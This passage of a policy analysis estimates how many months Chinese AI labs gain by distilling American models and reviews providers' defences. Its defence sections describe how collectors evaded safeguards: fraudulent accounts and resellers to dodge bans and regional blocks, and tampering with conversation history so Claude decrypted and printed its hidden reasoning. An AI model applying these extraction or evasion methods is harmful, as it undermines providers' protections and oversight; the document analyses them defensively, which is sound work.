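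But he doubts that ideas alone can offset a tenfold gap in chips. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't removed their need to find out what works. Leaders also learn from followers, especially when followers publish their models.

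Ho thinks using the leaders' models looks more promising. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's output. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, these versions matched models pre-trained with several times more compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they matched models pre-trained with at least a hundred times more. Ho distrusts a method whose benefit varies that much between tests, so he also looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as much training text. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, and do slightly worse on many tests.

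From this Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can let a company get several times as much out of its computing power. If "several" means three to six, the formula gives five to eight months at thirteenfold growth. IFP's fourfold gain falls within the three-to-six range, but both estimates draw on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

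DeepSeek also had advantages in those experiments that a company copying Claude or ChatGPT lacks, because it was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning. Its smaller students did worse. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Ho points out that a company that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error.

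Nathan Lambert is also cautious about how much the known copying achieved. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he agrees that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much more quickly. But he calls the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic had described "very mixed", and notes that outsiders don't know how much else the same companies used Claude for.

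Several other kinds of help don't fit neatly under any of Ho's headings. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased practice tasks, spying, researchers who return to China, and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work. An engineer who uses Claude to fix a program benefits even if nobody trains a model on the answers. Cutting off access to prevent distillation would also stop this help, and so might add some months to the leader's advantage.

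CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, lists smuggled chips with espionage and distillation among the ways China makes up for its shortage of computing power. If IFP's count misses some of the smuggled chips, the real ratio is below 16, and some of what looks like copying is the result of extra hardware.

A leader can't keep everything secret while it sells products. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, an August 2026 essay, quotes a source who believes that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, DeepSeek had considered air taxis and nuclear fusion. ChatGPT showed that large language models were worth the money, and OpenAI could not have hidden that without giving up the business.

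In the formula, separate gains multiply, and the months they are worth add up. If bought data, leaked ideas and good engineering together let a Chinese company get twice as much out of its chips, distillation has to supply only the other doubling in the observed fourfold gain. Distillation is then worth a little over three months instead of 6.5. No published evidence rules out that split.

### Could the history of the gap settle it?

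The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that this steady lag is a sign of copying. The institute thinks independent invention explains the lag less well than a regular cycle in which Chinese companies distil a new American model and release their own a few months later. It concludes that without distillation the American lead might be "far larger than seven months".

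But the formula also predicts a steady lag without any copying, as long as both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate. Epoch AI weakly favours that explanation. Ho guesses that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the ratio of computing power between the two countries' companies hasn't changed much.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, is more careful, although this Washington think tank also wants stronger action against distillation. SCSP says that benchmark data alone can't separate China's own progress from gains due to copying. Its chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the gap falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widening to about 9 by November 2025. The gap narrowed fastest more than a year before Anthropic disclosed very large-scale copying in February and June 2026. Chinese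 companies may have copied heavily before then without anyone noticing, but the timing doesn't support a simple link between more distillation and a smaller gap.

ByteDance may provide a better test. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. The Hindustan Times reports that he acknowledged this was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance still has its chips, its researchers and access to everything that American companies publish, so if it falls behind other Chinese companies over the next year, the drop would be better evidence of the effect of distillation alone than any subtraction. The test is limited because nobody outside ByteDance knows how much it copied before the ban or how strictly it will enforce the ban.

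### Anthropic's claim of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for competition with China. It says that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which is much larger than IFP's estimate. The two figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's depends on closing loopholes in the chip controls as well as disrupting distillation, while IFP's assumes a change only in copying.

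Applied to IFP's figures, the formula roughly implies that ending distillation would be enough to reach a 13-month lead, just above the bottom of Anthropic's range, with no change in chips. A 24-month lead at thirteenfold annual growth would require about 170 times as much effective compute, more than ten times the present ratio.

Anthropic's paper cites smaller ratios than that. It mentions a study estimating that America would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened access to American chips, which would be worth about 11 months of lead. The paper also cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. A fiftyfold advantage would be worth about 18 months, but that ratio would apply only if Chinese companies lost nearly all use of American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American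 chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

The upper half of the range therefore requires something beyond chips and distillation. Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because a company with more of them can run more experiments, find better methods and, increasingly, use its own models to do the research. That could make the leader's advantage in effective compute much larger than its advantage in hardware. But it would also speed up the frontier, and at thirtyfold annual growth, a 24-month lead requires a 900-fold advantage. The bottom of Anthropic's range is plausible, but the top depends on the leader's research speeding up while the followers' does not.

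The company's critics have mostly attacked parts of the paper other than its estimate of 12 to 24 months. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven of its assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He does not dispute the estimate, but he doubts that a lead over the next two years would decide very much.

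Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now gives 2028. Ding also rejects the claim that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. His research on more than ten earlier technologies found that they spread slowly, and electricity took decades to transform armed forces. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of chip controls have time to build up. For example, China could develop its own advanced chips, which would shrink the lead that the controls had secured.

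He is least persuasive on distillation, which he discusses only in a ChinAI footnote. He cites Lambert's warning that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American developers, and asks whether a company that settled book piracy claims for $1.5 billion should be the one to complain. Both are reasonable points about policy, but neither affects how many months Chinese companies gain by copying.

Ding's argument about slow adoption is stronger for armies and economies than for AI research. A laboratory can use a new model to help develop the next one as soon as training finishes, and Anthropic's hope for a compounding lead depends on this. Ding's counterexample is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. The experiment shows early friction in one small team, but not that the friction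 would last long enough to cancel a one-year lead.

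## What a follower gains from a rival's outputs

IFP's estimate implies that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. Whether that is plausible depends on which parts of training a rival's outputs can replace, because a follower must do the rest with the chips it has.

Distillation originally meant training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a large model gave to all its possible answers. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech systems. Outsiders can't do this to Claude or ChatGPT, as Lambert explains in Interconnects, because the companies that sell access don't expose the information required. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that people now commonly use distillation to make synthetic training data, meaning examples written by a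 model.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and according to Toner, most people accept academics distilling commercial models for research, as long as they aren't building a competitor. The dispute is over companies that covertly distil others' models to build rival products, and over how much they gain.

### From a rival's answers to a trained model

A follower usually starts with a model it has already pre-trained and chooses tasks that use a skill it wants to improve. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists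 the usual targets as mathematics and science, programming with tools, image understanding and general reasoning.

The follower then collects the rival's answers, preferably with the reasoning traces. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, which helps little with the next problem. The trace contains the approach, the checks and the wrong turns, so a model trained to write such traces learns how to work through problems. Leading companies usually hide the full traces, and followers work hard to recover them.

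The follower then filters the rival's outputs. A program can check a number or run a piece of code, but most other work needs a strong model as a judge. Z.ai used Claude for this. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributes more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai and says that most of them cleaned up material Z.ai had already distilled. Some researchers skip filtering. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained on all of DeepSeek R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems, although about one in seven was wrong.

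Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make each next word in the examples more likely. This takes much less computing than pre-training because there is far less text.

Finally, the follower runs its own reinforcement learning, which makes the model's successful attempts at tasks more likely. A rival's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. GRPO, DeepSeek's training rule, compares the current probability that the model would write an attempt with the probability when the attempt was written. For a rival's answer, the second probability comes from the rival's model, and the follower's own model might almost never have written that answer. The follower therefore has to generate the attempts itself, which Lambert says takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning.

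| Stage | What a rival's outputs can replace | What the follower still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Little directly | Nearly all of the computing |
| Tasks and worked examples | Much of the work of human experts | Get access, choose skills, filter |
| Fine-tuning | The examples, but not the training | A modest amount of computing |
| Reinforcement learning | Part of the task-writing and grading, and a better starting point | Generate the attempts and train on them |

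The last row shows that a rival's model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that some collectors wanted Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers against a list of criteria. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments. None of this supplies the attempts at the tasks, but it saves followers the expensive work of writing and grading tasks themselves.

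### Why copying takes less computing than discovery

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how much computation discovery takes. It describes R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions at that stage. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Some ran to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

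Each attempt yielded very little information. DeepSeek scored it on whether the final answer was right and whether the layout followed the rules, so the score didn't identify which of several thousand steps had helped. A worked solution provides much more information because it gives the model a target for every word. Training on a finished text is also faster than generating one, because the chips can process all the words together instead of producing them one at a time.

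The weaker the model, the worse this gets. GRPO judges each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If all 16 attempts at a question fail, none is rewarded above the others for being correct, so the model learns nothing about how to solve it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16.

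| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average attempts per success | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% |
| 5% | 20 | 56% |
| 20% | 5 | 97% |

A model that succeeds 1% of the time wastes about 85% of its groups. If fine-tuning on a rival's solutions raises its success rate to 20%, the same chips produce more than six times as many useful groups. A follower can get some of this benefit without a rival by starting on easier questions, so the calculation overstates the advantage for any developer that plans its training well. But it explains why a rival's solutions help most with skills the follower's model barely has, and less once the model succeeds regularly by itself.

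DeepSeek used worked examples even when it had no better model of its own to learn from. To make R1, it trained a model on a few thousand conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on the best of its own answers, and finished with another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. To pass R1's abilities on to smaller models, it instead fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples.

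### Controlled comparisons

DeepSeek ran the cleanest test by training the same model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects the results. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after distillation, which here means training on R1's outputs. On MATH, an easier test, the scores were 91.6% and 94.3%, so distillation helped far more on the harder problems.

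Other teams then trained DeepSeek's distilled models further with reinforcement learning. The table uses the survey's best result for each model size.

| Size of student | AIME 2024 after distillation | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 69.8% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 79.7% |

The largest student matched R1, its far larger teacher. A year's AIME has only 30 questions and these teams used different methods, so a gap of a few points means little. But the 32-billion-parameter model scored far higher when distillation came before reinforcement learning (almost 80%) than with reinforcement learning alone (47%). The survey also notes that researchers have been working on the weakness of reinforcement learning in small models. If they succeed, the 47% will understate what a follower could do without a teacher.

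The amount of copied material also matters, but more for some skills than for others. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared Qwen models fine-tuned on about 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning traces with the models that DeepSeek had distilled on its much larger set.

| Size of student | AIME, 1,000 traces | AIME, large set | GPQA, 1,000 traces | GPQA, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
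| 1.5 billion | 7% | 40% | 18% | 40% |
| 7 billion | 10% | 37% | 17% | 52% |
| 14 billion | 23% | 59% | 41% | 56% |
| 32 billion | 37% | 83% | 60% | 60% |

With a thousand traces, the largest model matched its DeepSeek counterpart on GPQA's science questions but got less than half as many AIME questions right. Small models fell well short on both. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because DeepSeek started some of its students from versions of Qwen that already specialised in mathematics. Still, it suggests that a follower with a large model can learn some things from a small collection of traces, and that blocking most of its requests would not necessarily remove most of the benefit.

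These experiments are a poor guide to the frontier, because the students were small and companies such as Moonshot AI train very large models. Size seems to matter a lot, because R1-Zero, which is as large as R1, reached most of R1's score by trial and error. It scored 71.0% on AIME in the survey's table and 77.9% in DeepSeek's paper, against R1's 79.8%. That gap of two to nine points is much smaller than the 26 points between the two 32-billion-parameter models. R1's examples didn't come from a stronger model, so this is not a direct test of distillation, but it shows that a large model needs less help with problems whose answers a program can check.

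The scores above are also all for mathematics and science questions, while followers have mostly sought help with programming and with agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task using other software. Anthropic reports that its own research found "significant uplift" in these areas from fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected. It also found that distillation can improve dangerous biological and cyber skills even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on them, which would mean that general reasoning carries over. These would be the most relevant experiments, but Anthropic has not published their design or any numbers.

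### How much followers have collected

In February 2026, three American companies described campaigns to collect their models' outputs. In a memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, TechInformed reported. Google had seen campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to Fox News. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based these attributions on network addresses, payment methods and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

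By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' requests |
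| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning traces, answers to some customers' requests |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Reasoning traces, cleaning of copied data, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Examples based on customers' coding sessions |

The totals can't be used to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek collected at more than three times Moonshot's daily rate, though its total is half as large. The counts also leave out methods used by two companies. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently so it could keep the exchanges. Both methods spread the collection over ordinary users, which makes it harder to count.

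Not every exchange is a training example, however. Alibaba also used Claude for engineering and research on new model designs. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, so part of their traffic served customers, though Anthropic says both companies saved exchanges for training. Better detection may also explain part of the increase since February.

Lambert estimated from the February counts that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped to build, contained 20 billion, and he thinks a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. On the same assumption, the September counts come to between two and five trillion tokens, at least a hundred times Olmo's set. Much of that would be duplication, housekeeping and long inputs, so the useful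 amount is surely smaller, perhaps much smaller.

The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese groups. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises a joint advisory that the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued on 8 September. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

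The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Outsiders cannot verify the accusation because only the American companies can see their own logs. The companies and agencies also share information, so their accounts aren't fully independent. But several providers have reported the same pattern on different models, which makes an outright denial hard to believe.

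Nobody has published a before-and-after measurement of distillation's effect on a model. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic observed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could in principle have compared that model with its predecessor on the skills MiniMax had targeted. The comparison would not separate the effect of copying from other changes between the models, but it would be better evidence of what MiniMax gained than the number of exchanges.

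The number of exchanges a company collects is a bad predictor of how good its models are. Alibaba collected about eight times as many per day as Z.ai, yet Z.ai made the strongest Chinese model on CAISI's tests in July. This does not show that copying is useless, because Z.ai may have copied more from other American models, and copied data takes time to turn into a new release. But a company's exchange count can't be used to estimate how many months it gained.

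### Sceptics and believers

Lambert would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a time gap. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would have a negligible effect on its V4 model, but that the much larger campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their post-training. He also stresses that using another model's answers is a research problem, since copied data sometimes makes the model trained on it worse.

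The September disclosure makes part of this out of date. DeepSeek collected about 80 times as much data in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so the company was no longer running a small experiment. His point that the data is hard to use has held up better. A follower that is good at mixing copied data into its own training may gain much more than one that collects ten times as much.

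Another sceptical argument is that the largest gains come from the follower's own reinforcement learning, which cannot use a rival's answers. On this view, copied solutions only get that training started, and R1-Zero showed that a model can start without them. American companies pay experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same at home but copy because it is cheaper and quicker.

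This is right about the mechanism, and R1-Zero is good evidence for it. But R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek's V3 base model, and the American agencies say that DeepSeek used outputs from American models to help train V3 as well as R1. If any of those outputs went into the base model, R1-Zero benefited from them too. The agencies may instead mean the finished version of V3, and the summary of the advisory doesn't specify which. R1-Zero also learned from problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning gets a weaker signal when nobody can easily tell whether a long task succeeded, and a rival's model is more useful there, both for supplying examples and for grading attempts.

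Chan (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that distillation can improve models only "to a limited extent" and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He cites original work by Chinese companies as evidence. DeepSeek has designed a less computationally demanding form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other, and Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot has its own version for very long texts. Chan attributes the small gap to efficiency, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors.

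His examples show that these companies would remain competent without copying, but they don't show the most that copying could add. An inventive company can still save months by using a rival's answers. The list of causes in his testimony is more useful, since distillation is only one of them.

Officials take the opposite view. The joint advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes. Anthropic says that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The scale of collection supports the claim about strategy, since opening thousands of fraudulent accounts is deliberate. It is weaker evidence of how much the companies gained. Copying is cheap compared with buying or smuggling chips, as Lambert points out, so a company would do a lot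 of it even if the benefit were moderate.

The agencies' argument about cost is stronger. They object that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained through distillation. Anyone who uses that figure to judge how efficiently DeepSeek turns chips into capability will therefore overrate its methods.

Wildeford and Bearman make the most careful case for concern in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. They worry that the gains from copying compound, because a follower that copies programming skill gets a better assistant for writing its own training software, producing data and running tests, and so starts the next round of development from a stronger position. They also think copying makes Chinese companies look more independent than they are, and compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers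 overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

Wildeford and Bearman concede that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed". Compounding is plausible, and Alibaba's use of Claude for its own research shows one way it could happen, although that help came from direct access rather than distillation. The size of any compounding effect depends on how much programming assistants speed up a follower that is short of chips. If the follower's main constraint is chips for experiments, better programming will help only a little.

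A rough calculation can put a bound on the dispute. If post-training takes a share *s* of the computing needed to build a model, and copying lets a follower skip a fraction *c* of that share, the follower needs only 1 − *sc* as much computing. That is like having 1/(1 − *sc*) times as many chips. SemiAnalysis estimates *s* at 55% for OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. The months below use the thirteenfold yearly growth implied by IFP's figures.

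| Share of computing that goes to post-training | Fraction that copying saves | Equivalent increase in chips | Months of lag saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (early 2024) | All | 1.05 times | 0.2 |
| 55% (late 2026) | Half | 1.4 times | 1.5 |
| 55% (late 2026) | All | 2.2 times | 3.7 |

Saving all of it is unrealistic, since a follower has to generate its own attempts in reinforcement learning. On these assumptions, a follower gains less than four months from distillation and cannot reach IFP's fourfold gain, which would require copying to save three-quarters of all the computing. The calculation also suggests that copying helped very little in early 2024 and has become more useful as post-training has grown.

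The bound fails if copied answers can also substitute for pre-training. The GPQA results of the Qwen models distilled from R1 suggest that they can, but those models were small and the test was narrow. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is possible if the same substitution works for a very large model across many skills. If it works only for small models, two or three months is a better guess for distillation alone.

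## Access limits, terms of service and other defences against distillation

If distillation is worth between two and six and a half months to Chinese companies, American providers' defences determine how much of that time they can win back. A provider sells answers, so it can't simply stop giving them. It has to distinguish customers who train on its answers from those who only use them, or make the answers less useful for training. Either approach also burdens honest customers to some extent.

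### Terms of service and the law behind them

The leading providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. The collectors that Anthropic described in February broke these terms and its rules about which countries may use Claude. American companies have not always respected one another's terms either. At the trial in his case against OpenAI, Elon Musk conceded that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil each other's models.

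Terms of service bind only those who accept them. A laboratory that opens accounts under false names is hard to identify and harder to sue, and one that buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as SenseTime did, never accepted the terms. In practice, providers usually respond to a breach by closing the account.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, found few stronger legal claims. Copyright doesn't help, because an AI system can't be an author and collectors never see the provider's code. Patents are a poor fit too. Trade-secret law protects only what a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can read a model's answers. One American appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of online insurance quotes, but that case involved a private database and alleged copying of software.

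His conclusion about trade secrets assumed that collectors could not obtain full hidden reasoning. He wrote in July that the case would be different if they could, but that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic now says that users could sometimes get Claude to print reasoning that the company had encrypted. The encryption is also good evidence that the company tried to keep the reasoning secret. The trade secret claim is therefore stronger than it was in July, though a court might still reject it.

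Sokhansanj thinks the better legal route is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, merely breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under this act. Getting around a ban with false accounts or borrowed credentials may be a crime, so a provider improves its legal position by first banning the collector.

The act is easier to use against middlemen than against laboratories in China. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and such operators can start again under a new company name.

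### Keeping collectors out

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to subsidiaries of Chinese companies elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. A regional block stops a company from opening an account in its own name, but resellers buy access in permitted countries and pass on requests from China. CNAS found that the busiest reseller of Claude had made more than 50,000 sales, and that another reseller listed the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses.

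The regional block makes copying more expensive, but it also cuts off legal access for honest Chinese programmers and academics, many of whom buy from the same resellers as the collectors. Their ordinary questions mix with the collectors' requests, which makes the collectors harder to spot.

Providers also watch how customers behave. CNAS sorts the evidence into what the customer asks, who the customer appears to be, where the requests come from, and how the pattern changes over time. Thousands of accounts that send similar prompts, or that all switch to a new model on the day of its release, look suspicious even if each request is harmless. How much of this evidence a developer can see depends on how the customer accesses the model.

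| Route of the request | What the developer can see | Who holds the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the customer | Nearly everything | Nobody |
| Through a cloud company | Possibly very little | The cloud company, which may have promised its customers privacy |
| Through a service that spreads requests over several developers' models | The prompts, under the service's own account | The service, which has little reason to share it |
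| Through an unauthorised reseller | The prompts, under a false identity | The reseller, whose business is to hide it |

The second row covers a lot of business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the three companies' clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon's cloud service guarantees that it will not share customers' inputs or outputs with the companies whose models it sells. That promise matters to hospitals and banks, but it can also hide someone collecting outputs for distillation from the model's developer.

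When a provider finds a collector, it closes the accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's French article *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Collectors quickly replace closed accounts, so a ban mainly limits how much they get from each one, which makes speed important.

Anthropic also uses a classifier, a program that separates suspicious requests from harmless ones, to block attempts to extract reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says that the classifier works in two stages and wrongly flags less than 0.1% of the time. If that rate applies to each request, a business that sends 10,000 requests a day would have at most ten wrongly refused. Long automated tasks would be affected more. If errors fell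 at random, a task of 200 requests would have up to an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

The classifier's errors probably fall mostly on customers whose work resembles collecting outputs for distillation. Most customers will never be flagged, but researchers who study how models reason, or companies that generate training data for their own small models, may be flagged constantly.

### Hiding the reasoning

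The reasoning trace is the part of an answer that collectors most want. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the company protects Claude's reasoning by sending it to the customer's program in encrypted form. The program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Some collectors found they could alter the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

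Anthropic's system now checks that the encrypted reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. On several models, a second check lets only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, reuse it, so a banned collector can't easily use old transcripts on a new account.

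The checks cover Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on Anthropic's own service. They compare a conversation with its earlier version, so they don't depend on anyone judging whether a customer's questions look suspicious. They are therefore better suited than monitoring to customers whom the developer can't see.

Honest developers have to adapt because many programs summarise the older part of a long conversation or change the model's available tools partway through, and both now trigger the error. Anthropic offers replacements for these functions. A developer can also let the system discard the affected reasoning, but Claude then answers without it and may use many more tokens, which raises the bill. People who use Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

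The rest of a model's answer is still somewhat useful for training when the developer hides the reasoning trace. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the summaries that commercial frontier models show in place of their full reasoning. The small models gained a nontrivial amount of ability, even though the researchers did not try to select the best examples. Allouah and colleagues also cite Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a summary and a final answer, then used the reconstructions as training data.

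Summaries and answers probably leak more in some fields than in others. In software engineering, the customer has to see the files the model edits, the commands it runs and the finished program, and a follower can learn from all of these. Chinese companies have mostly sought abilities in programming and long tasks with tools, and hiding the reasoning protects those abilities least.

Showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning also makes it harder for them to check how the model reached its conclusion, so a lawyer or an engineer has to rely more on trust.

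### Altering the answers

A provider can also alter its answers so that people can still use them but a student model learns less from them. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game. The provider can distort its answers only up to a limit, because customers would leave if the answers got much worse, and the student can choose which of the released answers to learn from.

They compared two defences. Antidistillation sampling steers the model away from words that would teach a student most. To find those words, the provider runs a small stand-in student alongside its own model and estimates how each word would change it, which is slow. The researchers' own method, Product-of-Experts, is cheaper because it needs only the two models' predictions. It chooses each next word with probability proportional to

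(large model's probability)^(1 − γ) × (small model's probability)^γ,

where γ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the large model gives a good next step a 90% chance and a bad one 10%, while the small model gives them 30% and 70%. At γ = 0.65, the value in one of the experiments, the provider would choose the good step only about 55% of the time. The defence works by holding back exactly the things that the large model knows and the small one doesn't, which is also why it makes the large model less accurate.

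The researchers tested both defences on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH problems. The provider's model had 7 billion parameters and the student had 3 billion. One student weighted all the released answers equally, and the other gave more weight to those it learned most from.

| Test and defence | Provider's score | Student that trains on everything equally | Student that favours useful answers | Time to generate |
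|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, no defence | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling cut the score of a student model that did not select its training examples by 23 points, but cut the score of one that did by only 5. Selecting examples well avoided more than three-quarters of the loss, without any extra requests to the provider. The provider's own accuracy fell by 5 points, and it took nearly three times as long to answer. A real collector could do more than choose among existing answers, so the researchers regard the leak they measured as a minimum. The models were small and the tests covered only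 mathematics, so the exact scores are weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT. The results better support the general conclusion that a defence may do little against a student that selects its examples carefully, even if it looks strong against one that doesn't.

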